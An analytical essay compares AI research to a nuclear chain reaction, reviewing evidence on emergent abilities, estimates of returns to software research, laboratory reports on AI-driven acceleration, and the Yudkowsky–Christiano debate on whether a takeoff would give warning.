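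The chain reaction metaphor describes feedback. In the power-law model, r is the same at every level of A, so no level of ability is special. A capability threshold matters to the loop only if crossing it strengthens the feedback. Von Neumann's critical size worked this way, and Yudkowsky suggests a similar route through hardware. Better algorithms make extra hardware more useful, and extra hardware makes better algorithms more useful, much as an innovation that costs $1 million and improves everything by 1 percent is worthwhile for a $1 billion company but not for a $10 million one. A group that ran a promising design on 100,000 times as much computing power might therefore push k from below one to above one. But the computing power needed keeps changing as algorithms improve, so he thinks nobody can calculate a constant threshold. The critical mass of uranium also varies with its shape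 and surroundings.

### What makes a transition sharp

Physics also has thresholds in level, called phase transitions. Water is liquid at 1°C and, given time, ice at −1°C. Physicists study such changes by looking for an order parameter, a quantity that tracks the new structure, such as how regularly neighbouring molecules line up. Freezing does not need runaway growth, and if the temperature stays at −1°C, it ends once the water has turned to ice.

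Percolation, the sudden joining of scattered parts into a connected whole, is easier to calculate. In a simple model, links are added between random pairs from a large number of points, and c is the average number of links per point. While c is below one, the links form only small clusters. Above one, a single giant cluster appears, containing about 18 percent of the points at c = 1.1 and 80 percent at c = 2. The threshold is at one for the same reason as in a pile, because each point reached by following links leads on average to c new ones.

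The transition is sharp only if the network is large. With 1,000 points, chance blurs it over a range of c roughly 10 percent wide, and with a billion points the range is about 0.1 percent. A sharp transition also requires similar parts. Ice melts at one temperature, while butter, a mixture of fats, softens over many degrees. If separate regions of a network gained links at different rates, each would pass the threshold at its own time and the total would rise gradually.

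By these criteria, a neural network with billions of similar weights is a better candidate for a sharp transition than AI research, which combines many unlike tasks. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on an artificial language whose rules limit which words go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone cannot. Performance on several narrow tasks suddenly began to improve once a model had learned the grammar and these rules. A percolation model of the links between things and their properties predicted how the point of sudden improvement moved when the researchers changed the structure of the data.

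### Chimpanzees and humans

The best-known evidence for a threshold in general ability comes from evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans have landed on the Moon. If a modest change in the brain made that difference, a modest improvement in AI might have a similarly large effect.

Yudkowsky also uses the comparison, but in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he guesses that the gap came from a chain of developments rather than a single step. Modelling other minds improved self-modelling, which helped to produce language, which led to politics and so to stronger selection for outwitting rivals. His 2013 paper uses the comparison to argue about returns to extra thinking. The brain consumes about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking was worth little, then a mutation that let the brain do the same work on slightly less energy should have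 led evolution to shrink it. Brains instead grew as their algorithms improved, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy. That is evidence against sharply diminishing returns, but it doesn't show a threshold.

The gap also looks more abrupt than it was because the intermediate species are extinct. By Yudkowsky's figures, the fourfold growth in brain size took about five million years.

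A rival explanation is that the threshold lies in accumulated culture. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and much better at passing on what they learn, and no human could reach the Moon alone. Suppose each generation makes one unit of new discoveries and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If it passes on half, knowledge levels off at 2 units, and if it passes on 99 percent, at 100 units, just as activity levels off in a subcritical pile with a neutron source. Now suppose old knowledge also leads to further discoveries, so that each generation hands on 101 percent of what it received, plus its own unit. After 1,000 generations the total is about 2 million units and still growing. On this account, humans could have passed a threshold in feedback without a jump in individual ability, and two species on either side of it could have almost identical brains.

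If so, AI can't repeat the gain just by becoming a little cleverer. Language models learn from human writing, so they already benefit from accumulated culture. Yudkowsky replies that humanity may be only 1 percent of the way past the threshold, since people can't copy complete skills from one mind to another as AIs might. He also considers whether the first 1 percent brought most of the benefit, but counters that the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing had.

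Yudkowsky treats general intelligence in a similar way. Humans can grasp concepts that chimpanzees can't represent, such as the number thirty-seven. He argues that there is probably room above the human level, since many people try and fail to understand linear algebra, though some suppose that a mind past the human threshold can understand anything. He is extremely sceptical that every large threshold lies in the past, but concedes that growth records can hardly confirm or refute such one-time gains. The evidence comes from a single species whose brains, population and language all changed, so we can't use it to separate their effects or locate another threshold.

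### Sudden abilities in language models

Language models are better evidence than one species because researchers can train many of them at different sizes and test them all. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They described performance as near random up to a "critical threshold" of scale and well above random beyond it, and compared the change to a phase transition. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion, so the threshold depended on the model family as well as the task. Wei and colleagues also expected better training data to lower such thresholds.

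*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both of which give an answer full credit or none. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the GPT-3 family improved smoothly with size. Testing with more questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance under the original scoring.

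A simple model reproduces the effect. Suppose an AI gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the result. It then completes an n-step task correctly with probability pⁿ. In the table, p rises by three percentage points at a time.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 50-step task | Average steps to the first error |
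|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 42% | 0.02% | 6 |
| 87% | 50% | 0.09% | 8 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 10 |
| 93% | 70% | 2.7% | 14 |
| 96% | 82% | 13% | 25 |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 100 |

The first nine points of improvement raise success on the 50-step task by less than 3 percentage points, while the next six raise it by 58 points. On a test with 100 such tasks, the AIs in the first two rows would probably score zero, and an observer might conclude that they had no relevant ability, even though their results on 5-step tasks would show that they did.

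The jump still matters to anyone who needs all 50 steps done correctly. But someone who knew the accuracy per step could have predicted it, and the accuracy at which it occurs depends on the length of the task. AI research includes both short and long tasks, so if accuracy rose steadily, the shorter tasks would become feasible before the longer ones. The total work AI could do would then rise more gradually than the 50-step column suggests.

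Real models don't follow the formula exactly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of numbers to look up and add to a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but its success rate fell below half within 15 steps. Accuracy per step fell during the task, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering avoided this problem. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in one turn, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. A change of method can therefore produce a large jump without any threshold in model size.

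Scoring also doesn't explain every sudden ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models assigned to the correct answers on multiple-choice exams. This continuous measure still showed a tipping point once the models' prediction error in training fell below a certain level. Lubana and colleagues add that partial credit can hide real differences. One measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used gives the wrong answers 22 and 11 the same score for 10 + 11, because each has one digit off by one.

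More recent experiments suggest that some jumps are real but depend partly on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, even under a continuous score. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. Researchers who train only one model at each size, as is usual, can therefore see a sudden jump where the chance of success has changed only a little. No model succeeded below a certain minimum size, but that minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

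Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when abilities appear during training in models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive saved versions of a model. The jump came at a different point in each run, though earlier on average in larger models. It coincided with the model learning which earlier words to attend to. In similar tasks, copying those attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump recovered most of the ability.

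*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a related change that occurred between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) into training. Models developed a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences and became sharply better at learning from their prompts.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends separating such cases from effects of scoring by changing the score, the prompts and the mix of easy and hard questions, and by looking for internal changes that precede the visible jump. Zhao, Baherwani and their colleagues studied narrow abilities in small models. A sudden gain in one skill would speed up AI research only if a lack of that skill had been holding the research back.

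### Infinity on one scale, 100 percent on another

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still have to choose a numerical scale. Ord illustrates this with chess, where the Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen at a roughly steady rate, so people often describe their progress as linear. But a program that gains 50 points a year improves its odds against a fixed opponent by a third every year, which is exponential growth.

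A measure can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. In the last column of the table above, the average number of steps to the first error rises from 6 to 100. One more percentage point of accuracy would make that average infinite, but only because the AI would no longer make mistakes on that kind of task.

Ord borrows a distinction from physics. A coordinate singularity is an infinity that comes from how something is measured, while an essential singularity remains under any choice of coordinates. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contains a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. Decades later, physicists established that this singularity was an artefact of his coordinates, but the one at the centre was not. An infinite time between failures is also a coordinate singularity, because it disappears when accuracy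 is measured instead.

Ord's warning also applies to a widely used measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the research group METR. This is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a person, that an AI can complete with a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Ord argues that this horizon could become infinite if an AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or needed far more examples than a person to learn something new.

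Sinha and colleagues measure the horizon in steps to show how exponential growth on one scale can be diminishing returns on another. In the simple pⁿ model, an AI with 99 percent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Doubling that to 138 requires 99.5 percent accuracy, and doubling it again requires 99.75 percent. Each doubling requires about half as much extra accuracy as the last.

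Some conclusions about growth still hold after a change of scale. If a measure reaches infinity at a finite date (singular growth), its logarithm does too, on the same date. But if a measure grows faster than exponentially without reaching infinity at a finite date, its logarithm may not grow faster than exponentially. For example, if A grows as e^(t²), its logarithm grows as t², which is slower than exponential. A faster-than-exponential rise in an index of AI ability is therefore weak evidence of an explosion unless there is a good reason to prefer that index to its logarithm.

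Ord's result holds only if each measure grows without bound whenever the other does. Computational efficiency and general ability may not be related this way. An AI with unlimited computing power might still do poorly at work whose quality no program can check, since much recent progress has relied on training with answers that a computer can verify.

The date on which an AI first completes a given task does not depend on the scale used to measure its ability. If an AI first completes a particular research project without help in March and a much harder one in June, the interval is three months whether ability is measured in Elo, odds or accuracy. A forecast that names the tasks and the time between them can therefore be proved wrong in cases where someone could defend a forecast of "exponential" progress by changing the measure.

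## How close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration

Loop strength does not depend on the size of the units used to measure ability. If every improvement counted for twice as many points, each point would do half as much for research, and the two changes would cancel out. When loop strength is above one, AI progress can keep accelerating without growth in human labour or hardware. Two papers from September and October 2026 try to estimate how far AI research is from that value. Both build on earlier attempts to estimate r, the returns to research, for software.

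### Estimates of r for software

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, which assumes both rates have been steady.

Tadepalli compares his estimate with several earlier ones. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs in 2024. In 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used data on computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made one estimate for vision and another for language models. Eth and Davidson gave only a range.

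| Source | Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | none | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the running of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

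Most of the ranges include values above and below one. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because each estimate depends on what its authors counted as research and as progress.

Tadepalli counts staff as the research input. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07. If computing power for experiments counts too, inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, and the same efficiency gains give an r of 0.8.

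The choice of efficiency measure matters even more. Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four estimates. The one closest to the quantity his model requires tracks the computing power needed to run an AI model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. That computing power fell 3.2-fold a year, which would give an r of about 1.4. The lowest estimate, about 9 percent a year, would give an r of 0.1.

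The low figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. The rest came from changes that help more as computing power grows.

If past algorithmic gains depended on growing compute, they may be a poor guide to progress on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which AI capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until someone trains a model with more compute. Past data would still show algorithms improving quickly, because compute kept growing. But the gains may have depended on compute only because laboratories expected it to grow. They had reason to look for algorithms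 that suited bigger computers, and might have found different ones on fixed hardware.

### What one more point of capability is worth

While people still do much of the research, better software adds less than proportionally to research effort, so an estimate of r isn't enough to calculate loop strength. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two further quantities. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

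They set r at 1 because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year, and laboratories' staff and chips have also grown about threefold a year. The second quantity is how much the index rises when algorithms improve. They estimate it at 6.5, based on how models' scores relate to their training compute. On that estimate, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index, and adding one point takes about 15 percent more efficiency.

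The third quantity is how much one more point raises the productivity of AI research. They say they have almost no evidence on this, so they calculate how large the increase would have to be. If r is 1, software that is 15 percent more efficient takes about 15 percent more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 percent to maintain that rate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

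Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded.

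Multiplying the three numbers, 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, gives a loop strength of about 0.6. By this calculation, the loop would have to become about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself, compared with the factor of 5 to 10 that Naam estimated.

Small changes in the assumptions move the result a long way:

| Assumption | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| As in the calibration | 0.6 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 0.3 |
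| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.2 |
| The last 8 of the 16 points produced the whole gain | 1.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and Anthropic also thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The poll asked about output on people's own projects, but research also needs computing power for experiments. In a model where staff account for half of research effort, and staff and computing power combine with σ equal to one, making staff four times as productive only doubles research effort. That gives the same 0.3 as the second row.

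The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that covers all the software involved in making a model, while the threefold figure covers only pretraining. Using the tenfold figure would double r if research inputs had grown only threefold. But inputs may have grown faster lately, which would lower r again. One sign of this is OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for internal coding.

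The last row matters most for judging how close the threshold is. Nine percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. If the whole contribution came from recent models, the latest points were worth about 17 percent each, and the loop has already passed the threshold of one.

They also suggest estimating the third quantity from spending. This method multiplies the value of one more point, measured in extra copies of the AI (15 to 30 percent in logarithmic terms), by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. No laboratory has published that share, but even at 30 percent per point, it would have to be at least half to reach the 15 percent threshold. The method assumes that laboratories spend efficiently and that the quality of AI labour can substitute for quantity.

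In a note about the paper, two of its authors, Cunningham and Whitfill of METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think an extended, rapid acceleration remains possible because the evidence for each bottleneck that could prevent it is not overwhelming.

### Whether recent trends are fast enough

In Tadepalli's model, a software intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. He asks whether they have been improving that fast, expressing each as a return with a threshold of 1.

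The r of 1.07 in the table above is his figure for efficiency returns. It means that each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling.

Nobody has published a full list of research tasks and which of them AI can do, so he measures capability by METR's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to more training compute. To estimate how much research work consists of long tasks, he uses the times that skilled people took on METR's test tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Together with a σ of 0.61 between tasks, these figures give capability returns of 3.45, with a 95 percent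 interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The estimate of 3.45 for capability returns is less secure than it looks. The 60 percent figure behind it depends on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If the fit includes all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over only about 30 percent of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. They also fall to about 1.4 if σ is zero, and to about 0.5 with both changes.

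To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew each input at random from a plausible range 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of the draws. In another 37 percent only efficiency fell short, in 7 percent only capability did, and in the remaining 7 percent both did. He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it partly reflects the ranges he chose, and because the data are noisy and come from the past.

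The simulations are more useful for identifying what to measure next, which is the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 percent of runs in the fastest fifth.

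The data come from different periods. The growth in staff dates from late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments. If a lack of it holds research back, an explosion is less likely than the simulations suggest.

### Feedback today and feedback later

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.6 for the loop strength need not conflict with Tadepalli's model, in which an explosion occurs about half the time. The estimate is for today's level of automation, while the model projects where the feedback would end up if the trends continued.

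In the simplest case in his model, AI can do enough of the tasks that total research capacity is the sum of human and AI labour. If efficiency also rises in step with the level of technology, the loop strength depends on r and on how much of the labour AI supplies. When AI supplies as much labour as people do, making AI 1 percent more efficient adds 0.5 percent to research capacity, so with an r of 1.07 the loop strength is 0.54. When AI supplies nine times as much labour as people, the same improvement adds 0.9 percent, and the loop strength is 0.96. The loop strength exceeds one only when AI supplies more than about 14 times as much labour as people.

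AI research could therefore be below the threshold now and still cross it later. But if r is below 1, this version of the loop never reaches the threshold, however much of the labour AI supplies. If r is exactly 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues use, the loop would approach the threshold without crossing it. The range around an estimate such as 1.07 runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so it doesn't settle whether AI research would eventually cross the threshold.

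### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most about automation of its own work. In May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code a day as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. According to an October securities filing, Claude wrote over 90 percent of the code in September, and the daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

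Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. According to Tadepalli, the company measured this kind of progress by sorting the work into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time it took, and having its own models rate how far AI had automated it. The company did not publish the list of tasks or the rating for each one, so Tadepalli could not use them in place of his estimate based on time horizons.

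Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on 129 occasions when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The best model in November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and the best in April 2026 won 64 percent. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done poorly, the change between models is more meaningful than either score.

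Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements are hard to compare because the first rests on an index of capability over time and the second is a general remark about causes.

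None of these figures measures loop strength, which depends on how much more research a better model makes possible. Suppose AI does 60 percent of the work at one laboratory, and the next model does the same share no better. The new model then adds no feedback. At a second laboratory, AI does 10 percent of the work and the next model does 20 percent. If AI's share takes no time and people spend all their time on the rest, research there becomes 12.5 percent faster, even though the second laboratory is much less automated.

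Another problem with measuring code is that code is only a means to better AI. When code becomes easier to produce, people write more of it, including code that nobody would have bothered with otherwise. Anthropic reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. That counts as four years of output, but the company might not have done the work without Claude.

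A low share of automation isn't reassuring either, because AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most direct outside evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewing internal data on models, staff and training compute and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

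The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at the 80 percent.

Fast progress can have causes other than feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April 2026, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new method can speed up progress even if people invented it without help from AI.

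AI can cause all of a speed-up without the loop having passed the threshold. If staff and hardware grow at a steady rate and loop strength stays constant below one, software progress settles at 1/(1 − loop strength) times the pace it would have without feedback. A subcritical pile multiplies its neutron source for the same reason. A loop strength of 0.5 doubles the pace, 0.6 multiplies it by 2.5, and 0.9 multiplies it by ten. In all three cases, progress would slow if staff and hardware stopped growing.

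A loop as strong as Cunningham and colleagues estimated could produce roughly the doubling found at Anthropic. A loop whose strength had already passed one would also double the pace before raising it further, so the finding fits either case.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a similar point. The company will consider progress "dramatically accelerated" if it is twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. But a laboratory could cross it with a loop strength of 0.5.

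Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, makes a stronger argument based on how long the faster pace lasts. Faster research makes new ideas harder to find sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues sets r to 1 and has research inputs tripling each year. Doubling the rate of software progress would then require research effort to grow ninefold a year. If staff and hardware still supply only a tripling, AI has to supply another tripling every year. A single improvement in tools would speed up progress only temporarily, so a doubled pace that lasts is much better evidence of feedback than one that appears for a few months.

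Estimates of how much AI must increase researchers' productivity to double overall AI progress vary widely. Cotra reasons that because training compute also contributes to capability, software progress would have to more than double, speeding up perhaps two to three times. If researchers' labour and experiments matter equally to software progress, that labour would have to become 4 to 9 times as productive, or perhaps 10 times now that the easier ideas have been found. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about 5 times. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, which Redwood Research takes to mean a gain of about 40 times.

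Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff now informally report a gain of about 12 times, up from 4 in the March poll. Taken at face value, that is another tripling, which would take about 7 points on the capability index at the calibration's threshold of 15 percent a point. If the company's internal models gained fewer than 7 points between the two reports, each point was worth more than the threshold on average. If staff account for only half of research effort, the cutoff would be between 3 and 4 points instead of 7.

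Both reports reflect people's beliefs about their own productivity, though, and the answers depend on the question asked. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

### Measurements that would help

Cunningham and colleagues list data that laboratories could collect and publish, and Tadepalli's results indicate which of them matter most.

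| Unknown quantity | Data that would help |
|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | The computing power needed each year to train and to run a model of fixed ability, at several scales |
| Growth in research inputs | Yearly spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, adjusted for price changes |
| The value of better AI to research | The research output of similar teams that use weaker and stronger models |
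| AI's contribution to progress | The share of technical advances that AI produced, and its results on real training problems |

The first row addresses Tadepalli's largest uncertainty. If laboratories tested the same improvements on small and large models, it would also show how much past progress depended on growing hardware.

The third row fills the gap in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, who suggest a randomised trial. Comparing models one point apart would work poorly, because the trial would have to distinguish a 9 percent gain from a 15 percent one. With models ten points apart, 9 percent a point would make research about 2.4 times as productive, and 15 percent a point more than 4 times. Even a fairly small trial might distinguish these, but the result would be an average over the ten points, and laboratories would have to repeat the trial as models improved.

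Selection effects could still bias a trial like this. METR (2026) reported in February that this problem was severe in its experiment with software developers, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI tended to drop out. Among newly recruited developers, the measured effect was only 4 percent, with a margin of error that included zero, but the true effect may have been much larger. Researchers who rely on the newest model might similarly refuse to go back to an older one. A laboratory could reduce the problem by assigning models to whole teams and choosing the projects before anyone knew which team would get which model.

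Secrecy is another obstacle. Anthropic told METR that it made its redactions to protect information that could speed up other developers. Training methods are sensitive for that reason, but publishing a percentage gain in research output per point of capability would give other developers little information about how Anthropic achieved it.

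## What the comparison implies about warning and control

People who liken AI research to a chain reaction often conclude that nobody will get a warning before the threshold or have time to act after it. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued in an online chat about whether there would be a warning. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had claimed in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it, and that the weaker system will already have large effects.

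### How much a near miss shows

Yudkowsky replied that even simple models of feedback don't behave this way. He wrote that "there is a very huge gap in output behavior" between a k of 0.999 and one of 1.001. Someone looking back can always find a precursor. For example, there was an almost critical pile "one hour earlier" than the first critical one, but it produced hardly any power.

He is right about the output. A pile with a k of 0.95 multiplies its neutron source by 20, and one with a k of 0.999 multiplies it by 1,000, so the first has about 95 percent of the second's k but only 2 percent of its activity. This supports his wider complaint that people expect a design with 95 percent of the technology to have at least 10 percent of the impact.

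The hour in the Fermi example reflects how fast his crew drew out the last rod, after weeks of stacking graphite. How long AI research spends just below its threshold depends on how much each new model strengthens the feedback loop, which we can't learn from uranium. Yudkowsky bases his own estimate, a month or possibly an hour, on human history. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time by evolutionary standards.

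Christiano expected AI's contribution to research to grow smoothly until people and AI together made progress twice as fast as before. The next doubling of the pace might take six months, and the one after that three. He thought AI could overtake human researchers as soon as it was roughly as fast as they were, and saw no reason why it would first have to be able to double its abilities in ten seconds. He reasoned that if a system could take off in a day, a system from years earlier could have taken off in a month, and would have done so first.

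Chicago Pile-1 fits this argument fairly well. Its builders raised k in small steps, so the reaction grew slowly when the pile first became supercritical. The 57th layer raised k to only 1.0006, and the crew would have needed several more layers to reach prompt criticality. A bomb skips this slow stage because it pushes its material together quickly. For AI, the equivalent step is the rise in loop strength from one model to the next, and its size is unknown.

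### Whether the economy would show it

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until the world abruptly ended. He argued that regulation and slow adoption already hold back the economy more than a lack of cleverness does. For example, researchers can design a vaccine in a day and then have to wait for permission to sell it. A laboratory prototype could therefore become dangerous before anyone had made much money from its predecessors.

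Christiano complained that this view predicts "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand", which makes it very hard to test. The two spent much of the conversation looking for a bet but did not agree on one.

Yudkowsky's reply is a good reason not to rely on economic output as an alarm, but a weaker reason to expect no warning at all, because people can also measure what happens inside AI laboratories. Christiano predicted that a series of coding assistants, each slightly less "crappy" than the last, would greatly speed up coding well before any takeoff. GovAI notes that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, so the precursors did arrive, though they would hardly show up in national accounts.

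### What Fermi knew

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for alarm because nobody understands AI as well as Fermi understood his pile. Fermi knew what would raise k and how narrow the margin was between a critical pile and a prompt critical one. He stopped at 1.0006 because he could predict what would happen if he went further. Inspectors and rulebooks would have done little for people who didn't understand how the pile worked. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well, so nobody knows where to stop.

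They concede that Fermi could have been wrong. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test released three times the expected energy because its designers had treated one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel as inert. A similar surprise in the pile might have raised k to 1.02 before anyone could react.

The original records suggest that Fermi knew less exactly in advance than this account implies. His team had measured k for each arrangement of uranium and graphite in separate experiments. Fermi concluded from the finished pile that those figures were probably 0.003 or 0.004 too low, an error of about half the margin between critical and prompt critical. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height the most cautious estimates called for. A crew that trusted those estimates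 and built to full height without taking readings would have gone well past the threshold.

The team used theory to decide which quantity to watch and measurement to find the threshold. AI researchers might therefore manage without a precise theory if they had a good enough instrument, but they would still need to know which quantity to track.

### Reading the threshold from below

Reactor operators watch the inverse of the neutron count because it shrinks in proportion to 1 − k. If k rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the count goes from 10 to 20 times the source, which by itself gives little idea of what comes next. The inverse falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and another step of the same size would take it to zero.

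To allow for the pile's growing size, Fermi plotted R²/A, where R is its effective radius and A is the foil count. Smyth explains that this quantity would have stayed constant if an infinitely large pile of the same material had a k of exactly one. It fell steadily instead, which showed that the material could go critical at some size, and the curve reached zero at that size.

The table shows how early the warning was available. Each forecast is the point where a straight line through the R²/A values in that row and the row above reaches zero.

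| Layers built | Foil count per minute | R²/A | Forecast critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

At 25 layers the count was about 1 percent of what it would be at 54, but the forecast was already within nine layers of the correct answer of about 56. The early forecasts were also too low, which is the safe direction, but that was luck. If the curve had bent the other way, straight-line forecasts would have overestimated how many layers the crew had left.

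The idea that a chain reaction gives no warning below the threshold is therefore true only for someone who watches its useful power.

### An inverse count for AI research

For AI, the nearest equivalent of the inverse count is the pace of software progress without feedback divided by the actual pace. With steady growth in staff and hardware, feedback below the threshold multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − loop strength), so this ratio equals 1 − loop strength.

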